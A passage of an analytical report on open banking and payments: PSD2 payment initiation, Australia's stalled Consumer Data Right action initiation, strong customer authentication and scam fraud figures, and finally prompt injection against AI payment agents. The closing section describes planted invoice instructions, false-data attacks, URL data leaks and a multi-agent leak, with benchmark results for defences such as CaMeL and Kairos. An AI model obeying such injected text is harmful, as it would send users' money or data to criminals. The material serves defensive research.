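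What happened after licensing is less clear. Some companies that had started before PSD2 told the European Commission that competition and innovation had not improved much, especially in Germany and the Nordic countries, where outside payment services like Sofort and Trustly already existed. They blamed poor interfaces and the banks' lack of incentive. The Bundesbank only began counting PISPs in 2022, four years after PSD2 took effect, so its figures can't be used to compare the periods before and after. From then until the end of 2024, domestic payments started by German-based PISPs stayed nearly flat at 84 million to 94 million per half-year, according to DBnomics' *Number of payment initiation services*.

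Pix, an instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020, soon became one of the most common ways to pay in the country. The central bank required large banks to offer it and made it free for individuals. People usually start a Pix payment in their own bank's app, so its success supports the same conclusion as iDEAL's, that payments from accounts spread quickly when all the main banks take part. Brazil also requires companies that start Pix payments from accounts at other institutions to get authorisation, so it isn't an example of payment initiation without a licence. Judging how widely payment initiation is used in Brazil requires counting the Pix payments those companies start rather than all Pix payments.

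### How much the licence explains

The licence probably explains only a small part of why payment initiation is still minor in the EU. Most outside companies got the heavier approval anyway, and it cost them much less than connecting to the banks. Growth also differed enormously between Germany and the UK under almost the same licence. The United States has no such licence, yet pay-by-bank is still uncommon at checkouts there. Banks' cooperation and the strength of existing payment methods fit the evidence better, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

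However, a comparison between countries wouldn't show the effect of a burden they all share. The licence could have kept out companies in both Germany and the UK, including some with better ideas than the ones that got in.

National authorities could help settle this by publishing how many companies applied for each kind of approval, how many withdrew or failed, how long they waited and what they spent, including on insurance. It would be especially useful to know how many AISPs considered adding payments but decided against it, and why. To measure the effect of SCA and faulty interfaces, shops could offer card payments, a PISP and a bank-run scheme at the same checkout and record where customers drop out of each.

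PSD3 may also provide a natural experiment. If the final law lets new companies put off buying insurance, as the Commission proposed, countries will probably introduce the change at different times. If applications jumped in the first countries to introduce it but not yet in the others, that would be good evidence that the insurance requirement had been keeping companies out.

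## Why Australia's law on third-party actions has not been put to use

Since August 2024, an Australian law has allowed ministers to make banks and energy companies act on instructions from outside companies, but no customer has yet been able to use it. Australia built read access first and has not yet added write access, which it planned as a later stage.

Australia's read access comes from the Consumer Data Right (CDR), which Parliament created in 2019. If a customer asks, a company that holds data about her must share it with an outside company the government has accredited. Legislators meant the CDR to cover the whole economy eventually. So far it covers banks, energy retailers and, since July 2026, some lenders that aren't banks.

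Suppose Ruth now lives in Melbourne. She can let an accredited app read her electricity use and look for a cheaper plan, but she has to make any switch herself. The government calls letting an app act for her "action initiation". *Consumer Data Right*, a 2022 consultation notice from Treasury, the finance ministry, lists the actions Treasury had in mind: making payments, opening and closing accounts, switching providers, and updating personal details such as an address.

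### Passing on an instruction and carrying it out

The 2024 Act creates two roles. An accredited action initiator takes Ruth's instruction and sends it to an action service provider, such as her bank, which carries it out. According to Pinsent Masons' *Australia plans 'reset' of its Consumer Data Right regime*, the provider must treat a valid instruction from an initiator as it would treat one from Ruth herself. The provider doesn't have to do anything it doesn't ordinarily do for customers, so an app can't make a bank open a type of account it doesn't offer.

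The CDR would regulate only how the instruction is sent. Suppose Ruth asks an app to pay her plumber $300. CDR rules would cover how she agrees to this and how the app passes the instruction to her bank. The transfer itself would come under existing payments law, and the CDR rules are not allowed to dictate how the bank processes the instruction. According to Richards's *CDR Action Initiation and the Complexity Curse* (2026), that seems to rule out even a deadline for completing it.

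The Act doesn't make any particular action available. Before Ruth could pay her plumber this way, a minister would have to consult the public and the main regulator concerned, declare bank payments to be an action, and make rules about who may initiate them. Officials would have to write technical standards. Companies would then need accreditation, and banks would have to build the connections.

| Date | Event |
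|---|---|
| October 2020 | An inquiry recommends adding actions to the CDR |
| September 2022 | Treasury publishes a draft law |
| Late 2022 | The bill enters Parliament |
| June 2023 | The government says it will prioritise actions |
| 9 August 2024 | The government announces a "reset" of the CDR and postpones actions |
| 15 August 2024 | The Senate passes the bill |
| May 2026 | Ministers have still not declared any action |

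When the government asked the 2020 inquiry how to add actions, banks were still setting up data sharing. The inquiry was not asked whether to add actions, and Richards notes that it gave no cost-benefit analysis for the particular ones it suggested.

By August 2024 the government's priorities had changed. In a statement published by Treasury (2024) six days before the Senate passed the bill, the minister said the government would not rush to declare actions until the CDR was "back on track". *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights* (Harrison, 2026) reports that there were still no rules or technical standards for any action in May 2026.

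The plans announced since then mostly concern expanding read access. Bacudo (2026), in *Australia unveils Financial Innovation Strategy for fintech*, reports that the government's September 2026 strategy for financial innovation includes work on letting taxpayers share their tax records through the CDR. In November, the mortgage brokers' association was pressing for the same thing (Tchetchenian (2026), in *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR*).

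### What data sharing cost, and how many people used it

The government said it was waiting because data sharing itself was in trouble. In 2023 it had commissioned Heidi Richards, who later wrote the 2026 article, to review what the CDR cost companies. She relied mainly on 26 interviews with banks, energy retailers, software suppliers, industry bodies and government agencies. According to *Rebooting the system*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, many companies required to share data had each spent more than A$1 million, including some smaller banks. The largest banks had each spent more than A$100 million since 2020. Only 0.31% of bank customers were using the CDR.

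If "the largest banks" means the four major ones, they had spent at least A$400 million between them. Treasury's *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025) reports 226,000 users for the first half of 2024, which works out to about A$1,770 per user. This figure makes the CDR look somewhat worse than it should, because much of the spending was a one-off and some of it modernised old computer systems that the banks might have replaced anyway. The interviews also included companies with an interest in lighter rules.

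Some of the cost came from how the government ran the CDR. It often changed the technical standards, and because these differed from standards abroad, software suppliers couldn't spread their costs by selling the same product in other countries. Mid-sized banks complained that their burden was heavier, relative to their size, than the major banks' was. In October 2025, Treasury consulted on letting 55 banks and credit unions opt out. FinTech Australia's *Policy Update* (2025) objected that much of the CDR's value comes from being a complete source of customers' data.

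Treasury blames the low use partly on privacy rules stricter than Australia's general privacy law. For example, an app could not get permission to use a consumer's data for more than 12 months, and when the permission ended, it had to delete or anonymise the data and anything derived from it. Many companies therefore kept using screen scraping, where an app logs in with the customer's banking password instead of using the Consumer Data Right (CDR). Tighter limits on viewing can backfire in this way, because an app with the password may be able to make payments as well as read the account.

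Harrison reports 1.2 million active users in May 2026, more than five times the 2024 figure if both figures count users in the same way. Low use was a good reason to postpone actions in 2024 but is a weaker one now.

### A change of minister

Stephen Jones, the minister who announced the reset, said in early 2025 that he was leaving politics. Capital Brief's *Open banking momentum fizzles again with minister's departure* reported that progress had stalled and that the extension to non-bank lenders would probably miss its end-of-February target.

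Treasury's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), an official list of planned financial regulation, shows that the government registered the rules just in time, on 3 March 2025. Jones's departure therefore did little damage to data sharing. It also cannot explain the government's original decision to postpone actions, made while he was minister. At most, it removed someone who might later have felt obliged to return to the postponed actions.

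### PayTo, and doubts from companies that might have gained

PayTo already gives Australians another way to authorise a business to debit their accounts. It runs on the New Payments Platform, the country's system for instant bank transfers, which reaches nearly every bank account. Treasury points out that payments have driven about half of open banking's growth in the UK, but that PayTo already offers Australians something similar.

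FinTech Australia, which represents financial technology companies, made much the same point about PayTo in its response to the 2022 draft law. Most of the 36 responses were cautiously supportive, Richards writes, but some companies that might have been expected to welcome the plan had doubts. Basiq, which sells CDR services, thought the draft didn't address a clear problem. Optus, a telecoms company, called it "a solution looking for a problem". The payments company Zepto was keener and wanted payments to be the first action.

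Banks had other priorities for payments. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA response* (2023) asked the government to put a new payments licence and measures against scams first. The views of consumer groups are harder to establish, because Richards quotes companies and a regulator but no consumer group.

PayTo is a convincing reason not to hurry with payments, but it can't open an account or change Ruth's electricity supplier, so it doesn't explain why nobody has started on those other actions.

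### A savings account that the app can't open

Those other actions raise a legal problem. Suppose Ruth's app finds a savings account with a better interest rate at another bank and instructs that bank to open one for her. Australian financial law regulates arranging a product for somebody as well as supplying it, so the app would probably need a financial services licence even if it only passed on the instruction. It might also have to follow the rules for companies that distribute financial products, which include reporting customers' complaints to the bank.

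The new bank must then check who Ruth is. Under anti-money-laundering rules, it can rely on another company's identity check only if the two have a written agreement and the bank can keep assessing the other company's procedures. The CDR is supposed to work without such agreements, so Ruth would have to leave the app and prove her identity to the bank separately.

Industry trials found similar obstacles. In a 2023 trial of mortgage refinancing, companies expected legal compliance to cost more than the technology. Participants in a 2024 exercise on energy switching concluded that retailers would not rely on a customer's CDR consent unless the law protected them from penalties under the energy rules.

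The Act protects companies that follow the CDR rules from liability, but only for the instruction. Suppose a thief uses a customer's app to send himself $800. If checking the customer's identity counts as part of the instruction, the bank may be protected. If it counts as part of carrying out the payment, the existing code on electronic payments may require the bank to reimburse the customer. The Act leaves that boundary to future rules.

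Richards concludes that the model can work only in the simplest cases. She is persuasive about bank accounts and mortgages but less so about payments. PSD2 also makes banks accept payment orders from companies they have no contract with, and it works because the same law determines who authenticates customers and who refunds them. Australia probably went wrong by leaving those questions open, not by separating the instruction from the payment.

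It is also hard to show that these conflicts caused the delay, because the government stopped before it drafted any rules. But the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the CDR's main regulator, had warned in 2022 that payments would be particularly complex, so ministers had some idea of how hard the work would be.

Brazil is making progress with a narrower approach, extending open banking to let people move personal loans between lenders. Its central bank regulates both open banking and consumer credit, so one authority can settle conflicts between the two. The original lender has to take part, but a new lender can choose whether to.

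### The planned licence for starting payments

Australia is preparing a licence for payment companies, outside the CDR. Under the draft law described in the Australian Government's *Regulation of Payment Service Providers* (2026), starting payments for customers would become a regulated financial service. A company would generally need a licence from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) and would have duties covering its conduct, risk management and dispute handling. If it also held money for payments, it would normally have to keep it in a separate trust account.

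A company would apparently need both accreditation from the ACCC and a licence from ASIC to initiate payments through the CDR, whereas PSD2 requires only one approval.

The government planned to introduce the bill in 2026. The new rules would start 12 months after final approval, and companies without a relevant licence would have another six months to apply. It makes sense to wait for this licence before declaring payments an action, though not to delay energy switching because of it. If payments were declared first, companies might build for one set of rules and soon have to rebuild for another.

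### Building read access first

Starting with read-only access, as Australia did, limits the financial damage from mistakes because outside companies cannot yet move money. The government can also reuse the accreditation system and the connections later. Some of that reuse looks realistic. The CDR has depended on one-time passwords, which raised security concerns, but from May 2027 companies must support authentication through the bank's own app, which would benefit payments too.

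Rules for third-party actions are much harder to reuse across industries than rules for data sharing. Sharing a customer's bank records and sharing her electricity records raise similar questions, so one set of rules can cover most of both. But opening a bank account and changing electricity supplier come under different laws and regulators and can go wrong in different ways, so each kind of action needs its own rules.

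Waiting for read access to succeed before allowing actions can also be circular. Treasury cites an ACCC finding that 2.1 million households were on electricity offers at least two years old and could save about A$317 a year by switching, or roughly A$670 million in total. An app that can only read shows Ruth the saving, but she still has to make the switch herself. Some people would probably start sharing their data only if the app could also switch for them, so the government may have been waiting for growth that depended on the feature it had postponed. The rise to 1.2 million users shows that read access can grow without actions, but nobody knows how many more people actions would have attracted.

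Customers can still delegate without an official route. An AI agent can log in with Ruth's password, as Sofort did. Scott Farrell, who designed the CDR and now chairs its standards body, warned in May 2026 about the combination of AI and screen scraping. Even an agent that isn't fully autonomous can use a password, so the matter may be more urgent than it seems from Treasury's *Financial Innovation Strategy* (2026), which describes fully autonomous agents in finance as still largely experimental.

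A designer of agent permissions can still reasonably start with read access. But they should choose at the outset one action to add later, such as switching an energy plan, and decide who will confirm the customer's identity and who will pay for mistakes. Australia left both questions until after banks had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on read access and were reluctant to take on another project.

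## Has authentication reduced payment fraud?

Europe, unlike Australia, decided early on who confirms a customer's identity, so it has several years of fraud figures for judging strong customer authentication (SCA). SCA has probably made it harder to pay with someone else's card. It is much less effective against fraudsters who persuade customers to approve payments themselves, and that kind of fraud is growing.

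### Payments with and without the check

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, which was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to the latest joint report by the EBA and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion and cards for €1.3 billion (A&O Shearman, *Key Takeaways From The EBA And ECB Joint 2025 Report*, 2025).

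The table's fraud rates come from the previous edition, as given in riskcompliance.biz's *ECB and EBA publish joint report on payment fraud*. The other columns come from Huertas and Schmidt's *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets and AI-linked fraud trends*.

| Payment type | Fraud as a share of value, first half of 2023 | Share of value checked with SCA, 2024 | Share of fraud losses that customers bore, 2024 |
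|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | 0.001% | 77% | about 85% |
| Cards | 0.031% | 64% | 38% |
| E-money (prepaid electronic balances) | 0.022% | 70% | 26% |

Cards are about 30 times as risky per euro as transfers, but far more money moves by transfer. Customers bore most of the loss on transfers, about €1.9 billion in 2024, largely because they were tricked into making the payments.

Card payments with strong customer authentication (SCA) had less fraud than those without it. The effect was less clear for credit transfers, and in some cases transfers with SCA had the higher fraud rate. Payments Industry Intelligence's *A deep dive into payment fraud in the EU* reports that in the previous edition, transfers without SCA had the higher fraud rates, in some cases three to five times higher.

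The check itself is unlikely to cause fraud. Huertas and Schmidt's explanation is more plausible: banks apply SCA to payments that were riskier to begin with. Suppose a bank handles €100 million of transfers to familiar payees and €100 million to new ones. Without any checks, thieves would steal €1,000 from the first group and €20,000 from the second. The bank checks only the payments to new payees and stops half the fraud among them. Those payments still contain €10,000 of fraud, ten times as much as the unchecked ones, even though the check worked.

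For cards, the comparison may instead overstate how much SCA reduces fraud. Thieves with stolen card numbers look for payments that skip the check, so SCA shifts some fraud to unchecked payments. The two groups also include different kinds of payments, since many unchecked card payments are contactless purchases in shops. The labels are unreliable too, because some payment companies recorded the wrong exemption or left fields blank.

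### Comparing countries and years

A comparison across borders avoids some of these problems, because where SCA applies depends on the law rather than on the bank's assessment of each payment. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where SCA isn't a legal requirement and shops often don't use it. SCA probably explains some of that gap. But a payment to a distant online shop differs in other ways from one to the local supermarket, and thieves have good reason to prefer countries without the check. If those countries introduced it too, some thieves would look for other targets.

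Britain allows a comparison over time. It began enforcing SCA for online card payments in March 2022. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, has figures for fraud with stolen card details online, by phone and by post:

| Year | Losses | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | £506.4 million | 2.05 million | £247 |
| 2021 | £412.5 million | 2.43 million | £170 |
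| 2023 | £360.5 million | 2.13 million | £169 |
| 2025 | £423.5 million | 3.20 million | £132 |

Losses fell by 13% between 2021 and 2023, but they had already fallen by 19% in the three years before, so the later fall is weak evidence that SCA reduced fraud. By 2025 losses were above their 2021 level. Some of that rise reflects growth in card spending, since card fraud of all kinds fell from 0.063% of spending in 2021 to 0.057% in 2025.

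UK Finance credits strong customer authentication and one-time passcodes with reducing the average loss per case, which was £300 in 2016. But more than three quarters of that fall had happened by 2021, before enforcement began, so enforcement can't have caused that part of it. Some banks' early use of passcodes may have contributed.

The EBA and the European Central Bank conclude that SCA has helped to reduce fraud, and for cards they are probably right. Nobody seems to know by how much, but a bank could find out by applying SCA to a random half of the payments that qualify for an exemption and comparing fraud rates between the two halves. The law already allows this, but no bank appears to have published such a trial.

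### A passcode read out over the phone

Thieves have also learned to trick customers into helping them. Suppose a caller tells Ruth that he works for her bank and that somebody is using her card. He says that to stop them, she must read him the code that has just arrived on her phone. The code actually adds her card to a digital wallet on his phone, which he then uses to buy things.

UK Finance describes this as a common way of misusing cards. The code shows that Ruth took part, but she thought she was blocking a thief. The code is also more useful to the fraudster than approval of one purchase, because he can keep using the wallet until somebody stops him.

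### Scams in which the customer pays

In an authorised push payment scam, the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money, without ever accessing her account. According to Huertas and Schmidt, such manipulation rose from roughly 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that it was the main type of fraud in nearly every country.

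UK losses from authorised scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%. The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when customers lost £316 million to authorised scams, 22% more than a year earlier, and £343.5 million to unauthorised fraud, 2% less (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). Authorised scams made up 48% of losses in that period, up from 35% in 2020.

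SCA can confirm who is making a payment but not whether someone is deceiving that person, as Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025) points out.

A better approval screen helps with some scams. UK Finance separates two kinds of case. In one, the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but a criminal has substituted his own account details. In the other, the victim pays the intended person, who is a fraudster. Banks can catch some substitutions by comparing the payee's name with the name on the account, a check most payment companies in the euro area have had to make since October 2025. In the UK, the share of scam losses from substitutions and impersonation fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

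Losses to fraudulent payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. If Ruth puts £15,000, about the average loss in an investment scam, into a fund that doesn't exist, her screen will show the right name and amount but nothing about the fund, which is what she has misunderstood. Repeating the check may not help either, since victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average and are normally the only ones who approve them.

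### Making banks refund the victims

Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to refund most victims of these scams. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay another UK account by Faster Payments or by CHAPS, a system for large transfers. Victims have 13 months to claim and can get back up to £85,000. Their bank may deduct up to £100 unless they are vulnerable, and may refuse the claim if they were particularly careless. The fraudster's bank pays half the refund. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after some in the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

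Seers reported for Reuters that, as of June 2026, no other country required such refunds. The EU's planned refund for bank impersonation scams is much narrower and wouldn't cover Ruth's imaginary fund.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned to assess its own rules, found that scams over Faster Payments were worth about 21% less in the rules' first year than in 2023. That is a fall of £73 million a year, compared with extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year for payment companies.

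Frontier Economics found that scams fell, while UK Finance reported a 19% rise. Frontier counted scams by the date of the payment, whereas UK Finance counts them when the bank closes the claim, so an investment scam from 2023 may appear in its figures for 2025. UK Finance (2026) objects that Frontier's method misses slow scams that victims haven't yet noticed. Frontier accepts this and draws no conclusion about those scams.

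A harder problem is that the rules applied to every company at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier relies partly on the finding that scams fell most at companies that started with the highest rates. That fits with liability making careless companies try harder, but unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average anyway.

Still, SCA was compulsory before and after October 2024, so stricter authentication probably didn't cause the fall. Payment companies said in interviews and surveys that the refund rules had been an important reason to improve their fraud controls. The clearest change was that every receiving company now had to pay half of the refund if a fraudster used one of its accounts. A receiving bank may notice that a new account is collecting money from strangers and passing it straight on, which Ruth cannot see.

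Frontier found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour, such as taking less care because they expected refunds, had affected the level of fraud. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rules. Companies refunded 65% of scam losses by value after the change, up from 54%. Many victims still don't get everything back, partly because the rules generally exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and between a person's own accounts.

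### No separate figures for payment initiation

These statistics don't show whether a payment through a PISP is safer than one Ruth makes in her bank's app. The joint European report divides fraud into credit transfers, direct debits, cards, cash withdrawals and e-money, so most PISP payments are counted as credit transfers and not reported separately. UK Finance divides authorised scams by six payment types and four channels, and neither list has a category for payment initiation or variable recurring payments (VRPs).

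VRPs are the best working example of payments under a standing mandate, but their safety record isn't public, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use them as a model for AI agents. For now, even a low fraud rate would be weak evidence of safety, because sweeping sends money to the customer's own account, where a thief would usually struggle to reach it. The useful figure would be the fraud rate for commercial VRPs alone, with payments outside the mandate counted separately from payments under mandates the customer was tricked into approving.

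### What the checks cost

The evidence on abandoned purchases is poor, and much of it comes from groups that stood to gain from the looser rules they wanted, such as the merchants and the Electronic Money Association. By contrast, *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* (McConvey, 2026) reports that customers increasingly accept extra checks that are clearly meant to prevent fraud. However, the article appeared in Biometric Update, which covers the industry that sells such checks, and customers who like a check in principle may still abandon a purchase when they face one.

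A small number of lost customers can outweigh the fraud prevented. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 payments of €60, and a check cuts fraud from 0.2% of their value to 0.1%. That saves €600. If the check also drives away 2% of honest buyers and the shop makes €12 on each sale, it loses €2,400 in profit. A check is much easier to justify on a first payment of £15,000 to a new investment company, because a customer making a genuine investment loses little by waiting a day, and the delay might let a deceived customer keep her savings.

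According to Frontier Economics, the scam controls that banks added after 2023 appear to have made some payments slower or more awkward, but there was limited evidence of wider harm to customers or businesses.

### Approving an AI agent's payment

Suppose Ruth's agent finds her £370 washing machine at a fake online shop and asks her to approve the payment. Her bank confirms that the account belongs to the company named on the screen, her fingerprint matches, and dynamic linking fixes the amount and the payee. The payment passes every check, but the washing machine never arrives.

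If a prompt injection had instead made the agent try to pay a thief without asking Ruth, the bank would have blocked the payment because it lacked her fingerprint. Requiring approval at the bank therefore protects her well against an agent that acts alone or changes a payment after she has approved it, much as SCA protects her against a thief who has only her card number. It protects her poorly when the agent is wrong about the purchase and she knows only what the agent told her. She may even be less able to spot the problem than an ordinary scam victim, who has at least seen the website.

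Asking her more often adds less protection than it seems to. If each approval gave Ruth a fresh 30% chance of noticing a fraud, ten approvals would give her a 97% chance. But the chances aren't independent if she approves all ten payments because of the same false belief, as the victims of romance scams do. (Those victims are by definition people who didn't notice in time, so their 9.7 payments can't show how often approval works.)

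Ruth's approval would be more useful if she also had information from someone other than the agent. The bank could tell her that the shop's account is nine days old, or that none of the bank's customers has paid the shop before. It could also hold a large first payment for a few hours while the receiving bank checks the account.

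## Can an AI agent's reading be kept apart from its actions?

A budgeting app's code doesn't follow instructions written in the transactions it displays, but prompt injection can make an AI agent do so. The agent's language model receives Ruth's request and text written by a stranger as one stretch of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which part to act on. This is the main technical reason to doubt that open banking's split would work for agents.

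### An invoice with an extra sentence

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to pay a plumber's invoice for £180, but a criminal has added a sentence to the file asking for £900 to be sent to a different account. If Ruth read that sentence, she would probably phone the plumber, but the agent may treat it as an instruction and order the £900 payment. The criminal doesn't need a stolen password or a fault in the bank's software.

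Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a file wouldn't help, because a genuine invoice is also a request to send money to an account, and Ruth wants the agent to act on it.

What an agent reads can steer what it does, and a tool that seems only to read can also send data out. To open a web page, the agent sends the page's address to somebody else's computer, and an address can contain other text. If an injection got Ruth's salary into the address, whoever ran the site would learn it.

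Ruth's bank can catch the first leak if it asks her to approve the payment, since her screen will show £900 and an unfamiliar name. It can't catch the second, because no money moves and the bank's part ended when it released the data.

### The first tests, in 2024

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that researchers still use. It simulates four settings, including a bank, and gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks. The bank has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and nine attacker's goals, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 cases for the bank and 629 across all four settings. In each case, the researchers plant the attacker's text where the agent will read it. Software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's goal or both.

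GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, carried out the attacker's goal in up to 48% of cases. The most effective of the simple defences resembled open banking's split. Before the agent read anything untrusted, the model chose the tools the task required, and the agent lost access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails could then read them but not send any. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many tasks needed only read access while the attacker needed write access.

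The same defence doesn't help with the plumber's invoice, because a tool that can pay him £180 can also pay a thief £900. In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests that assumed the attacker had complete control of the model. The most common root cause it lists, in 14 cases (78%), was that the attack required the same type of action as the task.

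### Newer models and stronger attackers

Models have become much harder to mislead since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

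The entrants had an easier task than most criminals because they could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to cause. But a criminal can try many targets. A false invoice that worked on 0.5% of agents would succeed about 50 times if it were sent to 10,000 of them.

Later models do better still. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's own tests, no attack succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls another model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on an external prompt injection benchmark.

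Kurakin, Karande and colleagues showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that these scores depend heavily on the attacker. Their attacker was a team of AI agents with up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted nearly every attack within the first 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy held out in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in only 66 after 320. Two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, held out in just one scenario each.

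The test favoured the attacker because Google's researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini and had chosen mostly harmless goals, such as logging a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model might be more suspicious of a £900 transfer to a stranger. Still, a near-perfect score may only mean that nobody has yet attacked the model hard enough.

An agent that resists an attack may still fail to pay Ruth's bill. In the *INFUSE* tests (2026), attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

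### False information in place of hidden orders

A criminal could divert a payment without giving the agent an order, using a fraud that people fall for too. He could make the agent believe that an email with new bank details came from the plumber. The agent would then try to pay the plumber, as Ruth asked, but send the money to the criminal's account.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, compared the two methods in a modified version of AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while false data that the model mistook for trustworthy information succeeded in 49.1% of 108. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions evidently doesn't teach it to question the data it reads.

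A second AI model that checked whether each action matched the user's request barely helped, and 45.4% of the attacks still succeeded. That makes sense, because paying the plumber matched the request.

Asking the user for approval didn't reliably stop the team's separate attacks on commercial coding agents. The agents asked before taking a harmful step, but the reasoning they showed the user was based on the false data, so the step looked safe. Ruth would have the same problem if her agent wrote the explanation on her approval screen. Her bank's screen at least shows the account that will receive the money.

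### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by a team that included some of AgentDojo's creators, tries to reduce the harm when a model is fooled. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as two language models, or two copies of one, with ordinary software between them.

With Ruth's invoice, the first model sees her request but not the file. It writes a short program to open the invoice, find the amount and account number, and pay that amount to that account. The second model reads the file and fills in the two values, but it has no tools, so it can't pay anyone. The software runs the program as written and records where each value came from.

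The criminal's extra sentence can't add a second payment, because the program contains only one. It might still make the second model return £900 and the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore also has rules about which data may go where. One rule could let the agent pay only accounts that Ruth has paid before. The software enforces these rules even if both models are misled.

CaMeL's drawback is that many tasks don't fit a plan written in advance. If the invoice reads "see attached schedule for the amount", an ordinary agent opens the schedule, but CaMeL's program fails unless the first model included that step.

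*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback with GPT-4.1, an older model, and compared CaMeL with two less rigid designs. Progent uses a language model to derive limits on the agent's tools from the task. Kairos, the team's own system, runs the agent in an isolated computer and inspects every file change and network request that leaves it. The table shows these results alongside those of Choi and colleagues, who ran CaMeL with its strictest rules.

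| Defence | Hidden instructions that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | False data attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.0% | 82.7% | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | not tested | not tested |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in both tests, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even greater loss of usefulness, with no successful attacks in 629 cases but only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed.

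Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance with newer models. On workplace tasks shared by several agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 13.4 percentage points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 21.6 points across all five models tested, probably because better models write better plans. But this team ran CaMeL without its data rules, and in tests by Choi and colleagues, a quarter of false data attacks got through that version. It may therefore leave newer models exposed to false data attacks, the type they handle worst.

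### Holding an action until someone can judge it

Kairos keeps more of the agent's usefulness because it can delay some decisions. Its operator lists trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted recipients. The software lets through whatever the list covers, which was 83% of actions in runs without an attack. It holds the rest, much as a bank delays a large first payment, until a separate language model or a person releases or refuses them. The agent carries on in the meantime where possible.

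That second judgement accounts for most of the difference. When the team had Kairos refuse everything the list didn't cover, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and security was no better.

Open-ended tasks are harder for these designs. *AgentDyn* (2026), a test in which the agent discovers what to do as it goes along, found that every defence it tried on GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. On the same test, Hempel and colleagues found that Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%, but also cut the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%.

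In a further test, attackers who adapted their text to Kairos succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks were on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, as in "Pay this invoice", and the judging model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. All these results come from simulated tools, so they don't show how Kairos would perform with a real bank account.

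### One agent to read and another to pay

A natural way to copy open banking is to give the reading token to one agent and the payment token to another, so that the agent that reads the invoice can't pay it and the agent that pays never opens it. Whether this works depends on what the two agents pass to each other.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could search a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the team to send a summary to a colleague, Julie. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address too. The search agent treated this text as untrusted, but the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the summary to both Julie and the outside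 address.

The team responded by passing instructions and data separately. The coordinator's instruction may not contain anything from a tool, and the data travels in labelled fields that the next agent's planning model never reads. With this change, none of the attacks in their main test succeeded on any of the five models. The change lowered the completion rate on the workplace tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

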